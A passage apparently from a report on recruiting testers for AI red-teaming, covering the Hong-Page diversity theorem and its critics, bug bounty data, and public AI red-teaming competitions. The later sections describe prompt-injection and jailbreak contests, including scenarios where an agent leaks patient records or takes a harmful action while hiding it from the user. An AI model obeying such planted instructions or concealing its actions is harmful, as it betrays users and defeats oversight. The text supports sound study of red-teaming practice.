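The proof has three steps. A big enough random group contains every type of solver, so it never gets stuck before reaching x\*. If N is much bigger still, the best type appears more than N₁ times, so the N₁ best solvers are all copies of it. Copies get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them, which by assumption sometimes fails.

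*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the theorem's assumptions, with four solutions, a to d, and three solvers.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

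Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. Ten copies of solver 1 also average 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. If solver 2 joins solver 1, the pair always reaches d. From a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 moves to d. Even the two weaker solvers, 2 and 3, average 0.81 as a pair, which is higher than the average for any number of copies of solver 1.

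Hong and Page also ran simulations in which no two solvers were identical. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12, and moved clockwise by one of them whenever that led to a better solution. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random group's lead shrank from about two points to one, because the larger group of top solvers was more varied.

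The solvers in these simulations hardly differed in skill. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. By contrast, in the telephone banking study that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, the best-qualified evaluators found nearly three times as many problems as non-specialists. Choosing testers at random gives up little skill when everyone is about equally able, but it could give up a lot in a pool as uneven as the one in the banking study.

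### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is in the diversity assumption, which requires only that some solver can move on from each solution, even if only to another of equal value. In her counterexample, the group can go back and forth between two equally good solutions and never reach the best one. The error is easy to repair, because the theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

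Thompson's objection to the copies is more serious. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Ten thousand throws produce the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. Unsurprisingly, all six together beat the best one alone. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't choose fifty people from six applicants, and people who work together divide the task instead of all doing the same part.

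Hong and Page acknowledged some of this in 2004. They described the identical best solvers as an artefact of the simplified version, which has finitely many solutions, and wrote that in a more general version the best solvers become similar but need not be the same. In practice, some groups of testers are more alike than others. The crowdworkers who tried variations of one template were fairly close to copies of one another, as are ten runs of the same program for generating test inputs, but ten experienced security specialists with different careers are not.

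Thompson also reran the simulation and disputed Hong and Page's explanation of the results. She reasoned that if diversity caused the random groups' success, the most diverse groups should do even better. But when she built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. In her view, the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

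Several philosophers and social scientists defended the original result. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected most of Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but found her discussion of randomisation valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replied that Thompson's argument about randomness fails and that the dispute shows why researchers need to be clearer about how to measure diversity.

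*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) supplies the evidence for that reply. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers position by position, so it counts steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from steps of 3, 1 and 2, although both solvers use the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups, without randomness, to cover as many different steps as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. This answers Thompson's point about randomness well, but not her objection to the theorem. It also suggests that organisers should care about how many different things a pool tries, and that counting the ways its members differ can mislead.

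Grim and colleagues then varied how random the problem was. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so the best solvers on one problem have no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues call them the luckiest solvers, because a real expert should do well on new problems of the same kind. To make the problem less random, they assigned random values only to occasional points and joined these points with straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between these points.

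On fully random problems, the original result held. Nine randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.8 and the nine best averaged 92.5, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Once the smoothing factor rose above 4, the best group won by a small margin. On these smoother problems, skill also carried over from one problem to another. Nearly all the top solvers had a step of 1, which let them climb a slope gradually, and a step of 12, which let them jump across a valley.

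The advantage switched back to the random groups when solvers could use a wider range of steps. At a smoothing factor of 8, this happened when the largest possible step increased from 12 to 24. The advantage also shifted from the best performers to random members as groups grew. In many respects, groups that mixed top performers with random solvers did better than either kind of group alone, as in the invented example of the experts and the community members.

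Smoothness applies to testing only by analogy, since nobody has measured it in a chatbot's flaws. Past success is a good guide to who will find flaws when techniques that work on one system usually work on the next, as with many kinds of break-in, and a developer should then give more weight to skill. It is a weaker guide when each flaw is specific to a language or a topic. Research on groups outside testing loosely fits this analogy. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity mattered more in estimating quantities and ability mattered more in hard technical or mathematical problems.

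Romaniega lists ten assumptions behind Hong and Page's theorem, several of them unstated in the original, including unlimited copies of each solver and full agreement among solvers about which solutions are better. He points out that under these assumptions the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously, which no real committee does. When he rules out copies and makes other changes he considers more realistic, he gets a theorem in which ability outweighs diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that, although diversity may sometimes beat ability, the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

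The theorem is therefore a poor foundation for public red-teaming. It shows that a group of weaker individuals can beat a group of stronger ones, but Romaniega's small example shows this more simply. We can't learn from the model how often this happens among real testers.

### Working together and working apart

Testing resembles Hong and Page's setting when testers build on each other's finds. Suppose a Tamil speaker notices that the insurer's chatbot gives different doses in Tamil and English, but doesn't know which is right. A pharmacist recognises the Tamil answer as an overdose for a child. An engineer then tries other medicines and finds that the Tamil answers leave out all the age limits. None of them would have got that far alone. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to this kind of superadditivity, in which tools achieve more together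 than separately. He contrasts it with a portfolio effect, like the gain from spreading investments.

Testers who work separately produce something closer to a portfolio effect. The pool finds every flaw that at least one person finds, but nobody can help a colleague who is stuck. If the organiser pays only the first person to report a flaw, testers also have a reason to keep half-finished discoveries to themselves. The shared-background calculation and Littlewood and colleagues' results apply directly to this situation and don't require copies or turn-taking, so they are the better argument for varied testers in most large exercises.

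Even when testers cooperate, their task differs from the one in Hong and Page's model. The model's solvers look for one best answer and always recognise an improvement. Testers look for many flaws, may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and sometimes submit mistaken reports.

Cooperation also has drawbacks, since testers who see each other's work may all pursue the same idea. Grim and colleagues compared turn-taking with a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at once and then all move to the best solution found so far. Varied groups had a greater advantage in the tournament than in turn-taking, so how an organiser arranges sharing can affect how much a group gains from its diversity. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, used simulations and experiments to compare people who build on a predecessor's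 solution with people who work alone and submit their best. The better arrangement depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

Who works next to whom may also matter. In the simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout. People with different knowledge did better in the long run when those with similar knowledge stayed together, because this preserved the differences across the network. An organiser might therefore let speakers of one language work as a group for a while before sharing their finds with everyone, although nobody seems to have compared these arrangements among red-teamers.

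### Diversity of approach and diversity of background

Hong and Page's theorem concerns only functional diversity, their term for differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They distinguish it from identity diversity, which covers demographic characteristics, cultural identity and ethnicity, as well as training and expertise. They think race, gender, age and geography plausibly influence how people approach problems, but the theorem does not prove this. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less mutual trust.

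Many people who cite the theorem skip this step. Grim and colleagues found this omission in arguments for recruiting more underrepresented groups into science and engineering, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces. They think such policies need separate evidence, because the model doesn't show that greater gender diversity would help science, just as their results on smoother problems don't show that it would harm science. Page is more careful in his book *The Difference*, where he recommends seeking people with "identities that translate into diverse perspectives and heuristics" (quoted in a 2007 review on the blog Crooked Timber). If an identity doesn't translate in this way, the argument gives no reason to expect it to improve results.

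The shared-background calculation makes the same leap by assuming that people of one background can find the flaw and others can't. This is nearly true of the wrong dose in Tigrinya, but much less obvious for a leak of private records. Two engineers from different continents may try much the same things if they took the same security course. And two sisters may find completely different flaws if one is a nurse and the other a tax adviser. Only evidence can show how far language, culture and personal experience change what testers find.

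An organiser can measure some of the differences between testers by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and recording who misses which, as the railway researchers did. If two groups have nearly the same miss rate on every flaw, replacing some members of one group with members of the other will add little, even if their backgrounds look very different. If the flaws that are hardest for one group are the easiest for the other, a mixed pool is worth paying for even when one group is weaker overall. But the organiser can plant only flaws that someone has already thought of, so this check won't identify the people who would notice the rest.

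## What bug bounties show about open pools

A developer that can't tell in advance who will notice a flaw can offer to pay whoever does. Companies have run such programs, called bug bounties, since the 1990s, and their records show what open pools of testers have found. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software, and only part of it applies to AI models.

### From offer to payment

A company starts a bug bounty by publishing rules on which products outsiders may test, which kinds of flaw it will pay for and how much it offers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, in 1995. Many large companies now run their own programmes, while others use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The industry calls anyone who takes part a security researcher,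 even someone who works in another field and found a flaw by accident.

A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a report explaining how to reproduce it. Staff then triage the report, which means checking whether it is valid, whether it duplicates an earlier one, and how severe the flaw is. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google. Security engineers assess each report and pass genuine problems to the responsible product teams. One report can reveal several bugs, but most reveal none. Reviewers set the payment from a published table and adjust it for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. In 2023, Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries.

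A company running a bug bounty pays for results rather than time, so researchers earn nothing for searches that find no flaws. Atefi and colleagues note that companies typically don't reward duplicates either, so if three people independently report the same flaw, usually only the first is paid.

This rule affects where people search. Suppose a day spent testing a company's login page is certain to reveal a flaw worth $1,000, but 20 people are testing that page and each is equally likely to report first. The day is worth an average of $50 to each of them. If a day spent testing an obscure settings page offers a 10% chance of finding a flaw worth the same amount, and nobody else is testing that page, the day is worth an average of $100.

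Paying only the first person to report a flaw therefore tends to spread researchers out. By contrast, the crowdworkers who red-teamed Anthropic's model could earn more by repeating variations of one template. But paying only the first report also rewards haste and wastes the work of anyone who finds the same flaw later. Once others have claimed the easy flaws in one programme, researchers also have a reason to leave it for a newer one.

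### What 35 programmes on HackerOne show

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using rewards paid between the platform's start in December 2013 and February 2016. They compared the number of flaws found in each programme, B, with the number of researchers, h, and found that

B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many flaws found (2^1.10 ≈ 2.14). Maillart and colleagues compared programmes that covered different systems, so this result is compatible with the coverage formula, in which each extra tester of the same system adds fewer new flaws than the one before.

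Part of the result probably comes from how researchers were counted. The paper describes h as the number of researchers enrolled in a programme, but its data consist of rewards, so it seems to count only people who earned at least one. On that count, 200 researchers must have found at least 200 flaws, so an exponent of about 1 is unsurprising. The extra 0.10 is informative because it means that doubling the number of successful researchers goes with about 7% more finds per researcher.

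Such a count would leave out people who searched and found nothing. Suppose 1,000 people test one company's products, and 100 of them earn rewards for 200 flaws. Another company attracts 10,000 people, of whom 200 earn rewards for 429 flaws. These two programmes fit the exponent of 1.10, yet the second needed ten times as many people to find about twice as many flaws. Unsuccessful researchers are common in practice. At Google, the vast majority of first-time submitters never go on to find a confirmed bug, according to Wang and colleagues.

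Well-known companies may also attract more researchers and have more flaws to find, because a large website has more code to search and finding a flaw there brings more prestige. Maillart and colleagues found that companies with more web traffic received more reports each month, even after allowing for the average reward. Their calculation of the exponent makes no such allowance, so it can't show that doubling a company's number of researchers will uncover twice as many flaws, let alone more than twice as many.

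Most researchers found very few bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues fitted a curve in which the frequency of a researcher's k-th find in a programme falls as k^−1.85, so second finds were about 28% as common as first finds, and tenth finds about 1.4% as common. The decline was slower when they followed researchers across all 35 programmes, with second finds about 48% as common as first finds and tenth finds about 9%.

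Maillart and colleagues attribute the steep decline to each person's limited skills and mindset. Once a researcher has found the flaws in a piece of software that her skills and mindset equip her to find, she has much more trouble finding others. They see this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory.

However, a mixture of casual and committed researchers would produce a similar curve. On the fitted curve, only 28% of people with one find go on to a second, but about 84% of those with ten go on to an eleventh. If researchers simply ran out of ideas, the chance of another find should fall with each one. Maillart and colleagues also report an upper limit on what one person finds in a programme, which would support their explanation, but they put it at about 40 flaws in one part of the paper and about 400 in another.

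The rate of discovery also fell after a programme's launch, in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. This means the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the hundredth about 16%. The pattern varied between companies. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its busiest period months after launch.

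The slowdown may mean that researchers have moved to other programmes rather than that the system is running out of flaws. In the simplest version of the monthly analysis, each new programme on the platform was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Researchers have a financial reason to move. Maillart and colleagues calculated the expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of finds by the total reward for that number. This payoff fell as researchers found more flaws within one programme, but rose slightly across all programmes.

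They advised companies to focus on recruiting newcomers to a programme rather than keeping those who had already done well. This advice makes sense if each person soon runs out of flaws they can find. But if a few committed researchers keep finding flaws for years, losing them could leave flaws undiscovered.

### How finds are spread across researchers

Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that most participants in several large programmes sold only one or two bugs. But the top 1% in the HackerOne data, six people, earned 161 bounties, about 27 each. The top 1% in Facebook's data were seven people with 274 bugs, about 39 each.

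If one person in a hundred is this productive, a company that picks 20 participants at random has an 18% chance of including at least one. With 300 participants, the chance is 95%, but recruiting that many at random is wasteful if most of the others submit one easy bug or none. A public offer can do better than a random draw because people with the right skills can see that the work suits them, though whether they take part depends partly on the money.

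### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google's bug bounty programme raised its maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the programme had not changed substantially since 2013, and those for the least sensitive systems stayed the same. Wang and colleagues at Google compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. After removing duplicates, they counted 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

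| Flaws | Found per month before | Found per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| In reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The elasticity is the percentage increase in flaws found divided by the percentage increase in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 0.21 for all flaws means that doubling the average reward is associated with finding about 21% more flaws. For flaws in the most sensitive systems, Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 7.24. Google went from receiving about one of these flaws every three months to more than three a month. Because these counts are so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4.

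The evidence that the money caused the change is much stronger for these top-tier flaws than for the total. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, beyond any existing trend. They estimated a jump of ten a month for all flaws, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. For top-tier flaws, the estimated jump was 2.3 a month and statistically significant (p = 0.028). Finds in the two comparison programmes hardly changed.

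Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in extra reports. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud flaws, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increase in top-tier flaws remained. They could not rule out other outside influences. The study period does have the advantage of predating the spread of AI tools for writing bug reports in 2025.

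After the rewards rose, about as many people submitted their first report each month as before. But a small group of the newcomers found far more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and none of the most productive newcomers had moved over from another Google programme. Existing participants also found more of the top-tier flaws and wrote more of the exceptional reports.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional researchers, who earn much of their income from bounties, from incidental ones, who come across a bug while using a product or look for bugs as a hobby. Most participants are incidental. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising the reward further hardly affects them. Professionals choose their targets by comparing rewards across companies. Some of the new arrivals may have come from other companies' bounties,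 but the data can't show this. The new arrivals may also have been no more skilled than earlier newcomers and worked harder because the reward was higher.

Whichever of these explanations is right, headcount is a poor measure of what an open pool offers. Google found more of the flaws it cared about most, with roughly the same flow of newcomers. Its open offer reached able people whom it had not picked out and whose interest depended on the reward. Google could have invited the existing participants, whose names it already had, but it could have invited the productive newcomers only if somebody there had known about them.

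### Outside and inside finders in Chrome and Firefox

Web browsers allow a more direct comparison between an open pool and a company's own staff, because both search the same code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

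Chrome paid $485 a day in rewards and Firefox paid $658, while one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day, according to the study's figures as quoted in Network Computing. To match the bounty program, an additional developer at Chrome, hired for about the same money, would have had to find more than a quarter of all the flaws in the advisories. The daily figures leave out the cost of the staff who check reports. They also leave out the hours that researchers spent without earning anything, which account for part of the saving. Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting typically did not pay as well as a full-time job and that most people who received a reward had received only one.

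Outsiders are more useful if they find flaws that insiders miss. Atefi and colleagues examined whether they do, using 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 from 2012 to 2022 for Firefox. Outsiders sent in 48% of Chromium's reports and 30% of Firefox's.

In both browsers, outside and inside reports differed significantly in severity, type of weakness, affected component, programming language and release type. In Chromium, insiders most often reported programs reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for them, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already freed. About 79% of outside reports concerned the releases that ordinary people use, compared with 50% of inside reports. In Firefox, the most common type of weakness was the same for both groups, but they most often reported on different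 components.

Some of these differences arise because automated tools, such as fuzzers, produced many of the inside reports. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) counts 7,505 inside reports on Chromium from such tools and 4,127 from staff. Staff and outsiders still differed without the tools' reports. In the releases for ordinary users, 43% of staff reports concerned memory-boundary errors, compared with 22% of outside reports, while outsiders reported more flaws in the user interface.

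The two studies disagree about severity. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that staff reports were more often critical or high in severity, and outside reports more often medium or low. Atefi and colleagues, who grouped staff and tools together as insiders, found that outsiders reported more of the critical flaws than insiders did. The data therefore support the claim that outsiders find different flaws more strongly than the claim that they find more severe ones. Even if the flaws are different, staff might have found them later.

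Attackers seem to look for yet another kind of flaw. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. Of the exploited Firefox flaws, 62.5% were critical, compared with 26% of the Firefox flaws that outsiders reported. Outsiders also reported relatively few flaws in the Firefox component that attackers exploited most. These samples are small, but they suggest that a bounty can reveal many flaws without concentrating on the most dangerous ones.

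In releases for ordinary users, more than one person independently found only 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's. Repairs account for some of this low overlap, because developers patched a fifth of the flaws within five days of the first report, and after that nobody could find them again. The Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates rise with the number of flaws reported only once, so an organiser who applies either to a bounty without allowing for repairs will overestimate what remains unfound.

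### Code that anyone can inspect

Critics often cite two cases from open-source software against Raymond's maxim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

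Large and busy files probably attract more developers and also have more room for mistakes, so the number of developers may not cause the mistakes. If it does, the problem is that many people write the code, perhaps without understanding each other's changes. This counts against the part of Raymond's argument that relies on co-developers, but it has little bearing on public red-teaming, because people who test a chatbot don't change the model.

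Heartbleed is harder to reconcile with the maxim. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of secure websites used. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory that could contain passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could read the code, yet the flaw went unreported for about two years, until an engineer at Google and a team at the security company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. OpenSSL had very little funding at the time and only a handful of developers.

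Defenders of the maxim reply that people don't necessarily inspect code just because it is open. Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but few had the skill, time and motive to examine it. The reply is fair, but it makes the maxim much less reassuring, because an organiser can't assume that everyone allowed to test a system will do so. A bounty gives people a motive to look, but it doesn't ensure that they will examine the dull or difficult parts of a system, and the HackerOne data suggest that well-known companies attract more attention than others.

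### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI companies also run ordinary software, such as apps, user accounts and payment systems, and the evidence from browsers and Google should apply to it fairly directly. OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and *Security on the Path to AGI* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the maximum would rise to $100,000. The company raised its rewards again on 2 November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional finds is still $100,000 before bonuses, but can reach $172,000 with them.

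Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. It would have earned $6,500 before and could now earn $51,577 with bonuses. This figure and the $172,000 in the title are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made.

The new bonuses favour skilled and regular participants. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and has introduced five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. This nearly reverses Maillart and colleagues' advice to put newcomers first, but it fits Google's experience that existing researchers will look for more valuable flaws if the pay is good enough. OpenAI will also fund short campaigns on newly launched features, which should attract people before the easy flaws have been reported.

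Bug bounties work less well for failures of the model itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its original programme because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." In March 2026, the company opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for some risks specific to AI. Its rules (OpenAI, 2026) cover prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. They exclude jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps."

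The company needs a threshold such as 50% because a model can respond differently to the same input. Many software bugs appear every time someone follows the right steps, so staff can confirm a report by reproducing the bug once. With a model, they have to estimate how often the attack works. Suppose they try an attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. They would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and reject one with a true success rate of 60% about 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors but cost more.

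A failure can do harm even if it's rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 20 times, and a million people ask that question, about 50,000 will get the dangerous answer. A bounty that pays only for failures that happen at least half the time would give testers no financial incentive to report this one.

Model failures are also harder to judge and to tell apart than ordinary software bugs. Most engineers will agree that a website shouldn't let strangers into a customer's account, but reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is biased or a refusal too cautious. Paying only the first person to report a flaw also requires a way to tell whether two reports describe the same one. If two people get a model to give bad medical advice with different questions, it may be unclear whether the second has found anything new. A broad definition of the flaw would deny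 the second person a reward for a real discovery, while a narrow one would encourage researchers to submit many rewordings of the same question.

The last difficulty is that flaws in AI systems are harder to repair. A programmer can usually correct one faulty line without affecting the rest of the program, but a developer who retrains a model to stop one bad answer may miss close variants of it or change answers that were fine. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that the safety programme exists "to reward for bug fixes" and can't pay for requests to improve a product in general. A report from the pharmacy assistant who got the wrong dose in Tigrinya might count as such a request. The insurer could easily block that one question, but the chatbot may be unreliable about medicines in Tigrinya generally, which no single fix would correct.

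## Public competitions to break AI systems

Organisers of a public competition choose in advance which behaviour counts as a failure, give everyone access to the same models for a few days or weeks, and offer prizes to people who produce that behaviour. This settles much of what a company running a bug bounty has to decide for each report, such as whether a bad answer counts as a flaw and whether somebody has already reported it. Thousands of people have joined such competitions since 2023. The results give some idea of whether a large pool succeeds because many people contribute or because it happens to include a few exceptional ones.

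### Early exercises

Anthropic ran one of the first large exercises with hired workers rather than volunteers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The workers tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, without knowing which of several models they were talking to. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. They decided for themselves what was harmful and rated their own success after each conversation. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

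About 50 workers, or 15% of the total, made about 80% of the attacks. This figure measures effort rather than skill, since workers could keep taking on tasks for as long as they liked. Ganguli and colleagues therefore also estimated how effective each worker was, and found that some were particularly good at getting harmful answers. They don't report whether the busiest workers were also the most effective.

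The open instructions produced a wide range of attacks, including attempts to get insults and personal information from the models. When reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks by topic, they often had to use the label "Other". Even so, nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues thought that a pool with more specialists might have tried this.

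The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was much more public. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers provided 156 laptops and gave each participant 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 preset challenges as possible. They also brought in people who would not normally attend a hacker convention, such as community college students and more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa.

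Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had completed a challenge. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. The organisers published a fuller transparency report in April 2024 (Axios, *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*, 2024). According to ITPro Today, which took its figures from this report, judges accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty maths, 61% showing invented geography and 45% showing false statements about the law.

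These percentages make the models look easier to break than they were, because they leave out every conversation that a participant gave up on. Only about 15% of all conversations led to an accepted submission. The models also differed in ways that the data don't record, and the conversations weren't labeled with developers' names. According to the transparency report summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection.

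According to the same summary, many of the successful conversations were hard to tell apart from normal use, so people who mean no harm could get the same false answers by accident. This finding favours ordinary testers. But neither the slides nor the summary breaks the results down by participants' backgrounds, so the exercise can't show whether the students and the Greenwood residents found problems that the hackers missed.

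### Two competitions on AI agents

Later competitions moved from chatbots to AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long competition in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 of these succeeded.

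The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a specific action that the agent was supposed to refuse. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants had to get it to disclose another patient's information. An automated judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts.

The organisers give an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, although only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). The rates differ because the organisers divided successes by user sessions rather than by attempts, and a session could evidently include several attempts. A tester who makes 30 attempts over eight sessions and succeeds once has a success rate of 3.3% by attempts and 12.5% by sessions. If the 12.7% covers all sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging between three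 and four attempts each.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. All 41 scenarios involved prompt injection through material such as an email or a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

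After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2%. Participants could see an agent's response before asking for a judgement, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Dividing by submissions instead would raise the rate to 12.8%. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

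| Exercise | People | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 conversations | rated by the workers themselves | about 35% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | 15% |
| First agent competition, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 3.4% |
| Second agent competition, published in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

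The falling success rates are not good evidence that models became safer, because the exercises differed in their tasks, their judging and what counted as one attempt. For example, a DEF CON participant who failed eight times in one conversation and then succeeded would have a 100% success rate, because the table counts the whole conversation as a single attempt.

### Many contributors or a few rare ones

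Dziemian and colleagues say that contributions to the second agent competition followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small share of people account for most of the total. They warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

They also looked for attacks that worked in many situations with only small changes. They sampled 2,679 successful attacks, with no more than nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. Using software, they found five groups of very similar attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios.

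| Group | Scenarios in which it worked | Models on which it worked | Attacks in the group | People who contributed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Each of the four most widely applicable groups came from a different person. If the organisers had picked 20 of the 464 participants at random, they would have had only a 4% chance of including the person behind the largest group, and a 16% chance of including at least one of the four. This suggests that the size of the pool mattered mainly because a larger pool was more likely to include a few rare people.

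However, someone else might have found the same attacks if these four had not taken part. The fifth group shows that several people can arrive at similar attacks, which Dziemian and colleagues think may reflect shared knowledge of existing techniques. The four may also seem more isolated than they were, because the sample left out most of the successful attacks, and some of those may have closely resembled the ones in the table.

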